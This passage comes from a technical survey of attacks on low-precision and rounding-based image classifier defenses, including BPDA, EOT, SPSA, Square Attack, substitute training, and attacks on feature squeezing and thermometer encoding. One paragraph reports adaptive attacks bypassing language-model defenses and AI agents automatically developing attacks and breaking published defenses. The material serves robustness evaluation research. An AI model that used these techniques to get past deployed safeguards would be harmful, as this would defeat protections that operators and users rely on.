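This applies the straight-through estimator to the image instead of the weights. In the one-dimensional example, the attacker rounds 0.42 to 0.4, computes the score's derivative there (−1) and passes it back unchanged through the rounding step. With a step size of 0.05, the input moves to 0.47, 0.52 and then 0.57, where the classifier predicts B.

BPDA also works for operations inside the network. For example, a steep S-shaped curve can replace the sign function in a binarized network. The replacement should usually affect only the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used the smooth function in the forward pass, some attacks failed completely and others became many times less effective. Keeping the original operation in the forward pass ensures that the later layers' derivatives are calculated at values the network actually produces.

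Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. A network that rounds its activations in every layer also needs a stand-in at every layer, and the errors can build up. If a straight-through attack fails on such a network, the stand-in may be the cause.

Athalye and colleagues use a change of variables to get around vanishing gradients. Some defenses "purify" an image by moving it, over many steps, toward a set of plausible images. The attacker writes the image as h(z), where h is a smooth function whose outputs the purification leaves unchanged. The attacker can then search over z without computing gradients through the purification.

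### Averaging over randomness

Against a randomized defense, the attacker can average the gradients from several runs. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over random transformations t, using the identity

∇E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇L(f(t(x)), y)]

Athalye and colleagues defeated a defense that randomly set activations to zero, using ten runs per step. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at the common budget of 0.031. Another defense randomly resized and padded the image. Its creators had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

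*Securing LLMs in the Wild* lists EOT among the ways to attack heavily quantized networks, but averaging gradients alone doesn't work against rounding, even random rounding, because the gradient is zero in every run. Suppose the one-dimensional classifier rounds 0.42 down to 0.4 with 80% probability and up to 0.5 otherwise. The average score is then 0.13, the same as without rounding, and its slope is −1, but backpropagation through any single run still gives a gradient of zero. The identity fails here because the probabilities of rounding up or down depend on x. The attacker has to combine EOT with BPDA, or compare average scores at different inputs.

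Averaging does not remove a systematic error either. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this in a defense that adds a fixed bias to the scores a black-box attacker sees. Under EOT and a second adaptive attack, the defense held up better than two earlier defenses.

### Finite differences

An attacker who can query the model can estimate a slope without any backpropagation, by comparing the outputs on either side of a point:

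(s(x + h) − s(x − h)) / 2h

On a staircase, everything depends on the width h. At x = 0.42 with h = 0.01, the attacker compares 0.43 with 0.41. Both round to 0.4, so the estimate is zero. With h = 0.1, the attacker compares 0.52 with 0.32, which round to 0.5 and 0.3. The scores are 0.05 and 0.25, and the estimate is −0.2/0.2 = −1, exactly the slope of the classifier without rounding. Moving the input by 0.05 at a time in the direction that lowers the score gives:

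| Step | Input | Rounded input | Score | Estimate with h = 0.01 | Estimate with h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.6 | −0.05 (class B) | not needed | not needed |

An attacker who used only the narrow difference would never have left 0.42.

Rounding moves each of the two points by at most half a step, so for a slope of −1 the error of the estimate is at most Δ/2h, where Δ is the step size. If h is five times Δ, the error is at most 10%. If h is 0.01 and Δ is 0.1, the bound is 500%. With these values, the estimate is zero at 80% of all points and −5 at the other 20%, so only its average matches the true slope. But a very large h smooths over real curves in the network's output, so a careful attacker tries several values.

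*ZOO* (zeroth-order optimization, 2017) estimates the derivative for one pixel value at a time, by shifting the value slightly in each direction and comparing the network's outputs. It uses these estimates in a Carlini-Wagner attack. On ordinary networks it performs about as well as the white-box version but needs more iterations. A complete gradient for an image with 3,072 values requires 6,144 outputs, two per value. If pixel values are evenly distributed and the defense rounds them to 3 bits, a shift of 1/255 in each direction crosses a rounding edge only about 5% of the time, so most of the estimates are zero. Such small shifts may also be why ZOO failed on some networks with quantized activations.

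Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation (SPSA) changes all the inputs at once. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned this older optimization method into an attack. At each step, the attacker

1. draws a random vector v in which every entry is +1 or −1;
2. computes the difference between the outputs at x + δv and x − δv and divides it by 2δ;
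3. multiplies the result by v, which gives a rough gradient;
4. averages many such gradients, takes a step and projects the image back into the budget.

Suppose there are two inputs and the output has slope 3 in the first and 1 in the second. For v = (1, 1), the divided difference is 4 and the rough gradient is (4, 4). For v = (1, −1), the divided difference is 2 and the rough gradient is (2, −2). The average of the two rough gradients is (3, 1), the true gradient. With thousands of inputs, each rough gradient is very noisy, but rounding disrupts SPSA less than it disrupts a pixel-by-pixel method. In the 3-bit case, shifting all 3,072 values by 1/255 in each direction moves about 170 of them across a rounding edge, so the output nearly always changes.

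Uesato and colleagues tried SPSA on a defense that applies JPEG compression, which involves rounding, before classifying the image. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the defended network kept 15% accuracy against examples built on the undefended network with a budget of 2/255. SPSA reduced this to 0% with the same budget, but it requires orders of magnitude more computation than a gradient attack on a differentiable network.

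SPSA can also confirm that a network's gradients are useful to an attacker. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. In the L∞ version, it picks a square at a random position in the image, changes the pixels inside it by the full budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule during the search.

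The attack's large changes work well against a staircase-shaped output. On the one-dimensional classifier, the attack would try only 0.27 and 0.57, the two ends of the permitted range, so it would find the adversarial example on the first attempt half the time. But it gets no guidance when the output stays constant. In the table above, the score is 0.05 at both 0.47 and 0.52, so a search that accepts only improvements would reject a move from one to the other. A network that returns only coarse scores could slow the attack down in this way.

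On ImageNet, the Square Attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best comparable method. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that this black-box attack could beat gradient-based white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. So when a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, the white-box attack was not the best possible one, but gradient masking is only one possible reason.

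### Transfer from a smooth substitute

An attacker can also use the gradients of a similar network that doesn't round, instead of the quantized network's own. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker who follows the gradient of the unrounded score 0.55 − x reaches 0.57, which fools both classifiers. For a real quantized network, the obvious choice is the full-precision original.

If the original model is not available, the attacker can train a substitute. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 images, labeled them by querying the target model, and trained a substitute on the results. They then used the substitute's derivatives to create new images, labeled these the same way, and repeated the process. After 800 queries, a digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96% of the FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3, and one hosted by Google misclassified 89%.

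The method works less well if the substitute is a poor copy of the target. Neural-network substitutes agreed with a decision tree, whose output changes in jumps, on only 49–63% of test images, compared with 77–89% for the other types of model. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) get a closer copy by using the target's logits instead of its labels. They add different amounts of random noise to the images they want to attack, record the target's logits for each noisy version, and train the substitute to reproduce them, so that it learns how the logits change around each image. They then run a Carlini-Wagner attack on the substitute and check every result on the target. This defeated four defenses and found adversarial examples that two ordinary black-box attacks had missed.

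A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Uesato and colleagues tested a defense that cleans the image with a second neural network. The defense kept 75% accuracy against examples transferred from the undefended classifier, but PGD through both networks together reduced accuracy to 0%.

### From the 2018 survey to adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA and their other techniques to test nine defenses accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, including thermometer encoding, a form of input rounding. The attacks fully circumvented six of the seven and succeeded 45% of the time against the last, Defense-GAN. The other two defenses were forms of adversarial training, and the stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at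 a budget of 0.031.

The survey helped establish adaptive attacks as the standard test. An adaptive attacker designs the attack after the defense is final, knows exactly how the defense works, and must respect only the stated limits, such as the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues also recommend running many attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. They consider it meaningless to limit the attacker's computing time artificially, since making attacks ten times slower does not make a defense more robust.

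An adaptive attacker targeting a quantized network would know the rounding thresholds, try several stand-in derivatives and wide finite differences, and transfer adversarial examples from the full-precision version. Many evaluations have been less thorough. *Breaking TinyML* points out that the study that found 8-bit networks on small devices more robust to some attacks had only applied existing attacks.

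According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen more defenses, published between 2018 and 2020, and found that similar adaptive strategies could break them all. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed suite that *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes as several gradient-based attacks plus the Square Attack. A fixed suite is convenient, but it cannot adapt to the defense being tested. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) gives an example in which the problem is the attack's goal rather than the gradients. Some defenses add decoy classes to the network's output. The standard attacks count any change of class as a success, so they steer the image toward a decoy, which does the defender no harm. AutoAttack therefore greatly overestimates the robustness of these networks.

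Careful evaluations now compare attacks that use a model's true gradients with attacks that use several substitutes. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for defenses that compress and reconstruct an image to remove the perturbation. One model resisted attacks that used its true gradients but not BPDA or black-box attacks, which is the classic pattern of masking. Another model, which produced more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under all these attacks, and those using its true gradients were usually the strongest or nearly so. But at the large budget of 16/255, BPDA sometimes did better than the true gradients even on this model, so the amount of masking can depend on the budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes in its literature review that there is still no single test for all types of system.

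The same standard has spread to language models, where *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported almost no successful attacks. Tailoring attacks is also becoming automated. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to develop new attack algorithms and argues that any defense should at least be tested against this kind of automated search. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how many published defenses for image classifiers AI agents could break by themselves. The best combination of agents at the time broke 87% of the simplified versions written as teaching exercises and 37% of the defenses in researchers' original code.

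## Rounding the input: bit-depth reduction and thermometer encoding

Rounding the input is the simplest way to use low precision as a defense, because the network can stay in full precision. Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel value in fewer bits, and thermometer encoding replaces each value with a row of ones and zeros. Researchers reported good results for both in 2017 and 2018, but attacks designed for these defenses soon removed most of the apparent benefit.

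### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing, which uses rounding to detect adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 4 bits raised the average accuracy over eleven attacks from 2% to 45% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. They judged this too weak for rounding to serve as a defense on its own, even though the attacks were not designed to counter rounding.

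The detector runs the network on the original image and on several "squeezed" copies. One copy has fewer bits per pixel value. Another has passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. For color images, a third copy averages similar patches from different parts of the image (non-local means). The detector then computes

score = max over the squeezed copies of ‖p(x) − p(x_squeezed)‖₁

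where p is the network's list of class probabilities. The score is 0 if all the predictions are identical and 2 if the network is certain of one class for the original and of another for a copy.

Suppose there are three classes. A normal image might get the probabilities (0.92, 0.05, 0.03) before squeezing and (0.88, 0.08, 0.04) after, which gives a score of 0.08. An adversarial image might go from (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) to (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), which gives a score of 1.6. The detector rejects any image whose score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using only normal images, so that the detector would flag no more than 5% of them.

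| Dataset | Squeezed copies | Threshold | Adversarial examples detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, median filter | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, median filter, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, median filter, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

These rates depend on how many false alarms the operator accepts. When Xu and colleagues cut false alarms to 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 79% and 62% of successful adversarial examples, respectively.

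Rounding accounted for most of the detections on MNIST, where 1-bit rounding alone detected 90% of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone detected 83.6%, and adding the other two copies raised that by less than one percentage point. The best single bit depth, 4 bits, detected 44.6%. One-bit rounding detected only 1.3%, because it changed the predictions for normal color images so much that the threshold had to be 1.9997 out of a possible 2.

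The detector did worst against the oldest attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught 21% of FGSM and 55% of BIM examples, compared with 98–100% for the L2 and L∞ versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because FGSM and BIM make larger changes, whereas Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that works. An image just over the decision boundary is easy to push back across it. This suggests an attacker could get past the detector by moving the image further beyond the boundary.

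### An attack that checks the rounded image

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, first attacked rounding alone. They ran a Carlini-Wagner attack on the network without the rounding to keep gradients available. After every step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the network misclassified the result. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the smallest L2 distortion.

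The attack fooled the network on every MNIST image at 1 bit, with an average L2 distortion of 3.86, compared with 1.38 without rounding. At 2 bits the average was 1.69, and from 3 bits upward rounding made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, 3-bit rounding raised the average distortion from 0.214 to 0.945, but the attack again succeeded on every image.

With 1-bit rounding, a black pixel has to rise by 0.5 before it turns white. The L2 distortion of 3.86 in the 1-bit result is therefore enough to push about 60 of the 784 pixels just past the threshold (60 × 0.5² ≈ 3.86²). Rounding forces the attacker to make a large change to each pixel they flip, but they do not need to flip many. With 2 bits, the first threshold is only 1/6 above black, so much smaller changes are enough.

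To get past the full detector, He and colleagues needed an image that the network misclassified and whose squeezed copies received nearly the same probabilities as the original. They ran two copies of the network, one on the image and one on its median-filtered version, and used the gradients of both. The rounded version supplied no gradient, so they included it only when checking the score. They accepted an image if its score was below 0.3076, the threshold in an earlier version of feature squeezing.

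The attack succeeded on every image. The average distortion was 4.76 on MNIST, 23% more than for rounding alone, and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images had a lower average detector score than the originals (0.168 versus 0.225), meaning they would have appeared less suspicious.

The CIFAR-10 distortion was oddly lower for the whole detector than for rounding alone. An image with such a low score almost always has to fool the network after rounding too, so beating the detector should be at least as hard as beating rounding alone. The attack on rounding alone probably did not find the smallest perturbations, so the fourfold increase from 0.214 to 0.945 probably overstates how much rounding helped.

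He and colleagues also describe a way to search directly over rounded images. It assigns a probability to each possible level of each pixel and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, using the Gumbel-Softmax method. On 1-bit MNIST it also fooled the network every time, but with an average distortion of 7.49. Some of that distortion is unavoidable, since even the nearest rounded image is 2.57 away from the original on average.

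### Does a limit on each pixel save the detector?

Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their own MNIST network with the much stricter threshold of 0.0029. It succeeded on 68% of images when untargeted, meaning any wrong class counted, and on 44% or 24% when targeted at a particular class, depending on the class. They argued that even these figures are a poor measure of robustness, because the attacker could change any pixel by any amount and often produced unrecognizable images. When they clipped every change to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for the targeted ones.

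The objection is right that the attack does not show that the detector fails within an L∞ budget of 0.3, because the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.79 in Xu and colleagues' repetition. But "arbitrarily" is too strong, because the attack minimizes the L2 distortion, and He and colleagues reported how large that distortion was.

The objection also conflicts with how Xu and colleagues measured their own detector. Of the ten attacks behind the 98% detection rate on MNIST, six changed at least one pixel by more than 0.65 on average, and two of these changed pixels by the full range from black to white. If the detection rate includes images with changes this large, it should also count the ones the detector misses as failures. The untargeted images that evaded the detector also had similar total distortion, with an average L2 distortion of 2.80, compared with 2.87 and 3.22 for the ordinary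 L2 Carlini-Wagner images in the original test.

The 1% figure is also a poor estimate of what an attacker could do within the limit. An attack that is free to make large changes will rely on them, and clipping those changes then removes what made the attack work. A fair test would search within the limit from the start. Chen and colleagues did this for 1-bit rounding without a detector and fooled an ordinary network on about a quarter of the digits. The detector should be harder to fool than that, but nobody in this exchange ran the equivalent attack on it.

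The objection is weak for color images. An L2 distortion of 0.601 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of about 0.011, or 3 steps on the 0–255 scale, while the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distortion of up to 1.74. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they lacked a suitable implementation of the non-local means filter.

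### Stronger settings for ordinary attacks

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the detector without adapting the attack to it at all. They raised κ, the margin by which the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the wrong class win. With a large margin, the network still chooses the wrong class after squeezing, so the predictions agree and the score stays low. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10. For untargeted attacks on 100 images from each dataset, with the detector's original thresholds, the results were:

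| Dataset | κ | Success against the detector | Average L2 distortion | Average largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.243 |

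EAD, a variant that also penalizes the L1 norm, did better at small margins. On MNIST at κ = 20, it evaded the detector for 80% of images, compared with 15% for Carlini-Wagner. BIM also reached 100% on CIFAR-10 once its budget was 0.07, about 18/255.

The MNIST attacks again needed changes far above 0.3, so they do not refute robustness within that limit either, and Sharma and Chen concede that the BIM digits were clearly distorted. On CIFAR-10, full success required changes more than twice the usual budget of 8/255, but at κ = 10 a third of the attacks succeeded, and the largest change per image averaged close to that budget. The attacker knew nothing about the detector, so one who knew about it would succeed at least as often.

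### BPDA against bit-depth reduction

Rounding without a detector is easier to attack with BPDA. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against five image transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed or tested as defenses for ImageNet classifiers. They treated two of the baselines, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, as the identity function when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of the five defenses at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. Athalye and colleagues give no separate figure for bit-depth reduction, which was not one of the strongest defenses.

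Chen and colleagues provide the missing measurements, using a smooth stand-in instead of the identity. For rounding levels c₁ to c_k, it is

g(x) = Σ cₜ e^(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ e^(−α|x − cₜ|)

This is a weighted average of all the levels, with the most weight on the nearest ones. As α grows, g approaches the rounding function. When the defense rounds each value separately, g increases with x, so it changes the size of each gradient entry but not its sign. An L∞ attack that uses only the signs therefore takes the same steps with g as with the identity function.

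Rounding did little for ordinary networks on color images, as described earlier. A more promising use is to put it in front of a network that already has some robustness from adversarial training. Chen and colleagues tried this on five datasets, including German traffic signs (GTSRB):

| Dataset | Budget | Levels per value | Accuracy under attack without rounding | Accuracy under attack with rounding | Change in clean accuracy |
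|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 92.7% | 97.3% | −0.2 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 2 | 71.5% | 66.5% | −3.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | 45.5% | 46.8% | −0.7 points |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 8 | 74.3% | 74.5% | −1.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 8 | 5.2% | 12.9% | −2.4 points |

MNIST is the only dataset where the gain produces a highly robust network. The ImageNet figure more than doubles, but the attack, which used only ten steps, still succeeds on most images. The differences on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are too small to matter.

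### How thermometer encoding works

Bit-depth reduction still gives the network one number per pixel value. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, changed the form of the input as well. With l levels, a value x between 0 and 1 becomes a row of l entries, where entry k is

τₖ(x) = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not 0.7, so τ(0.66) = 1111110000. The number of ones rises with the pixel's brightness, like the liquid in a thermometer. The code for 0.33 is 1110000000, which differs from the code for 0.66 in three places, so brightness values that are further apart have codes that differ in more places.

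Thermometer encoding was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blame for adversarial examples. If a first-layer neuron receives the pixel value x itself, it multiplies x by a single weight, so its response to that pixel is a straight line. With a thermometer code, the neuron has a separate weight for each entry, so its response can be any staircase, such as one that rises at 0.3, falls at 0.5 and stays flat elsewhere. If all the weights are equal, the steps are even, so thermometer encoding includes simple rounding as a special case.

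A small change to an input value can still cross a threshold and change its code. The values 0.66 and 0.68 have the same code, but with the usual budget of about 0.031, an attacker can raise 0.68 to 0.711 and change the seventh entry from 0 to 1. With ten levels and evenly spread values, an attacker can change the code of about 56% of values, because they are within the budget of one of the nine thresholds between 0 and 1.

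### The original attack and the original claim

The codes are discrete, so ordinary PGD cannot follow a gradient through them. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed their own white-box attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). For each pixel value, it

1. lists the codes that a change within the budget could produce;
2. gives each of these codes a weight and feeds the network their weighted average;
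3. adjusts the weights by gradient steps that raise the loss;
4. makes the weights more extreme as the attack goes on, and finally picks the code with the largest weight.

For the value 0.68, the possible codes are 1111110000 and 1111111000. If the attack weights them equally, the network receives 0.5 as the seventh entry, which no real image could produce. The attack computes the weights from the "logits" in its name.

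Buckman and colleagues combined the encoding with adversarial training, using LS-PGA to generate the training examples. They reported that this raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, without lowering clean accuracy. The reported gain on MNIST was much smaller, from 93.20% to 94.30%. The 29-point gain on CIFAR-10 would have been a major advance, since adversarial training had been the only defense to hold up well on that dataset.

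In their own evaluation, adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at about 80%. The network's true accuracy under attack could therefore be no higher than 67%, and the fact that the black-box attack was stronger than the white-box attack was already a warning sign of gradient masking.

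### A smooth stand-in for the thermometer

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA, which needs a smooth function that resembles the code. They started from the distance by which x exceeds each threshold:

τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For x = 0.68 and ten levels, this gives 0.58 for the first entry, 0.08 for the sixth and 0 for the seventh and all later ones. Rounding every positive number up to 1 yields exactly the thermometer code. (The formula in the paper rounds down, which must be a slip, because it would turn nearly every entry into 0.)

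The derivative of τ̂ₖ is 1 when x is above the threshold k/l and 0 when it is below. By the chain rule, the attacker's gradient for the pixel value is therefore

∂L/∂x ≈ the sum of ∂L/∂τₖ over all entries that are currently 1

In the forward pass, the network still receives the true code. Suppose the derivatives of the loss with respect to the first six entries are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.2. They sum to 0.7, so the attacker raises the pixel from 0.68 to 0.711, which switches on the seventh entry.

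This is a crude approximation. The seventh entry is the one that changes, but its own derivative plays no part in the sum. A pixel value of 0.1 or less has no entries equal to 1, so its gradient is zero and the attack never moves it. The approximation was nevertheless good enough. At a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues found:

| Network | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
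|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, the encoding gave no measurable protection. Even at half the perturbation budget (0.015), accuracy was only 1%. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 30%, but adversarial training without the encoding reached 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust.

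LS-PGA probably failed because it evaluates the network on blended codes. Athalye and colleagues found that their own attack on this defense became many times less effective when they used the smooth function in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. LS-PGA's weakness also made training less effective, because the network learned to resist LS-PGA and not the stronger attack that came later.

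Training against a stronger attack might have recovered the lost 17 percentage points, but there is little reason to expect a gain beyond that. When Chen and colleagues retrained an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on images with simple rounding, its accuracy under attack was about 47%, compared with 45.5% without rounding. In a related experiment with a palette of 50 colors, accuracy under attack reached nearly 100% on the training images but stayed below 50% on new ones, so rounding did not help the network's robustness generalize.

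The thermometer network was also vulnerable to attacks that didn't differentiate through the encoding. Hashemi and colleagues trained four substitute models to imitate the adversarially trained version, then used them to build adversarial examples against it.

### Later discretization defenses

Fixed, evenly spaced levels don't depend on what the images look like, so an obvious improvement is to fit the levels to the data. Chen and colleagues tried two ways to do this. The first repeatedly picks the most common pixel value and discards all values near it, which keeps the levels apart. The second, a clustering method called k-medoids, picks levels that are close to as many pixels as possible.

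On Fashion-MNIST, choosing the levels with k-medoids instead of spacing them evenly raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 38% to 48%, and its clean accuracy from 77% to 82%. Fitting the levels hardly helped on color images. With 300 fitted colors, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46.7% accuracy, again about one point more than without rounding.

*Spartan Networks* (2018) extends thermometer encoding by letting the network learn its own thresholds, with the aim of passing on as little information as the task requires. The discrete steps saturate, which is meant to stop a perturbation from spreading through the layers. Learned thresholds can suit the data better, but the steps also remove the gradient, so a failed gradient attack would not show whether the steps stopped the perturbation or the attack lacked a gradient to follow.

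Recent papers still use bit-depth reduction, often as a point of comparison. *AdvAD* (2025), which proposes a new attack, lists it with JPEG compression as a "classic" transformation for testing attacks. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares its own defense, modeled on the eye, with 3-bit rounding, JPEG compression and adversarial training. The 2025 malware defense described earlier instead relies on rounding, but its tests could not rule out that all the attacks were too weak.

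JPEG compression is similar to bit-depth reduction, but it rounds the image's frequency components instead of its pixels. It has done no better against adaptive attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) tested four ImageNet-type classifiers with JPEG compression. Their clean accuracies ranged from 45% to 81%, and all four fell to 0% under PGD with BPDA and EOT. DRIFT's own defense, which uses several learned filters instead of rounding, kept 60% accuracy on one of these networks under the same kind of attack.

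Attackers can also train a stand-in instead of deriving one by hand. For defenses that compress and reconstruct an image, *Keep It Real* trains a neural network to imitate the whole defense and uses that network's derivatives in the backward pass. The same approach could work for any rounding scheme that an attacker can run often enough to collect training examples, even one with learned thresholds.

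Randomizing the rounding thresholds makes the defense harder to attack. In their MNIST detector, Xu and colleagues drew the threshold for 1-bit rounding from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625. The success rate of the untargeted adaptive attack, with no limit on pixel changes, fell from 68% to 17%. It rose to 46.5% when the attacker optimized against the thresholds 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, although the images became more distorted. Three thresholds only roughly approximate the distribution, so an attacker who averaged over more of them might do better.

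Levine and Feizi's random thresholds and Chen and colleagues' exhaustive check of rounded MNIST digits do not have this weakness, because both provide proven guarantees. Chen and colleagues' check certified 96.4% of digits at a budget of 0.1, compared with 94.2% for the best earlier method they cite, which was much more complicated.

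## Binarized and ternary networks: the claim of built-in robustness

Input rounding is a defense added in front of a network, but if binarized networks were themselves robust, a manufacturer who chose one-bit weights to save memory would also get protection without adding a defense. Galloway and colleagues made the strongest case for this built-in robustness in 2018. They claimed that binarization improves robustness against some attacks and at worst leaves it on par with full precision. They also warned that their plainest binarized networks masked their gradients, and much of the evidence for this masking comes from their own experiments.

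### Four versions of one network

Galloway and colleagues started with a small convolutional network from the tutorials of CleverHans, a software library of attacks. They built it in several sizes, mostly with 64, 128 or 256 filters in the first layer and twice as many in each later layer. The first layer always kept full precision. They compared four versions:

- The full-precision network.
- An unscaled binarized network, whose hidden weights and activations are −1 or +1.
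- A scaled binarized network, which also multiplies the hidden activations by a small learned number, such as 0.01.
- A randomly binarized network, which is scaled too but draws new weights for its third convolutional layer every time it runs.

In the random version, a stored weight w between −1 and 1 becomes +1 with probability (w + 1)/2 and −1 otherwise. Courbariaux and colleagues had described random binarization as a training method. Galloway and colleagues kept it on at test time as a defense against iterative attacks, randomizing the weights but not the activations.

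### A high score under FGSM

The unscaled network did far better than full precision when Galloway and colleagues attacked all the MNIST test digits with FGSM. For the largest networks, trained without adversarial examples, the accuracies were:

| Network | Clean images | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.2 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Transferred FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9% | 74% | 34% | 17% | 73% |
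| Unscaled binarized | 97.7% | 89% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Scaled binarized | 98.8% | 73% | 37% | 16% | 54% |

At a budget of 0.3, the unscaled network kept 78% accuracy and the full-precision network 17%. But the scaled network, which also has one-bit weights and activations in its hidden layers, kept only 16%. If low precision itself made the network robust, adding a scaling factor should not have removed the whole advantage.

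The comparison is imperfect because Galloway and colleagues trained the scaled network separately, and it also learned the task slightly better. A stricter test would rescale the logits of the trained, unscaled network only for the attack, which is the idea behind the temperature scaling that Gupta and Ajanthan later used.

Five epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training with FGSM examples lowered the unscaled network's accuracy at 0.3 from 78% to 58%, while it raised the full-precision network's from 17% to 70%. Galloway and colleagues suspect that the training came too late, when most of the stored weights had already moved far from zero, so few of them still changed sign. But introducing the attack too early could stop the network from learning the ordinary task at all.

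With examples from 40-step PGD instead, the largest scaled network reached 85.6% under FGSM, about the same as full precision (85%). The smallest reached 67%, compared with 80% for full precision, so a binarized network seems to need more filters to benefit as much.

### Large logits and a saturated softmax

Galloway and colleagues traced the 78% to the size of the logits. The weights and activations of an ordinary network are mostly small numbers, whereas a binarized layer adds up products of size 1. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 576 such products, and even if their signs are random, the sum typically has a magnitude of about 24. In the network with 64 filters, the unscaled logits were about four times as large as those of the scaled and full-precision versions.

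The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, and the loss is computed from those probabilities. Suppose the correct class's logit is 5 higher than that of its only serious rival. The rival's probability is then about 0.007, which is also the derivative of the loss with respect to the rival's logit. If all the logits are four times as large, the gap is 20 and the derivative is about 0.000000002.

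FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not weaken the attack as long as the computer can represent it. When the correct class's logit leads by 20, its probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so that logit no longer contributes to the gradient. When the lead is a little over 100, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. Multiplying all the logits by four does not change which is highest, so the predictions stay the same.

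Defensive distillation, an earlier defense, has the same effect. It trains a network with its logits divided by a large temperature T and then deploys it without the division, so the softmax receives far larger logits than it did during training. Galloway and colleagues note that attackers had already defeated this defense, either by guessing T closely enough or by using a black-box attack.

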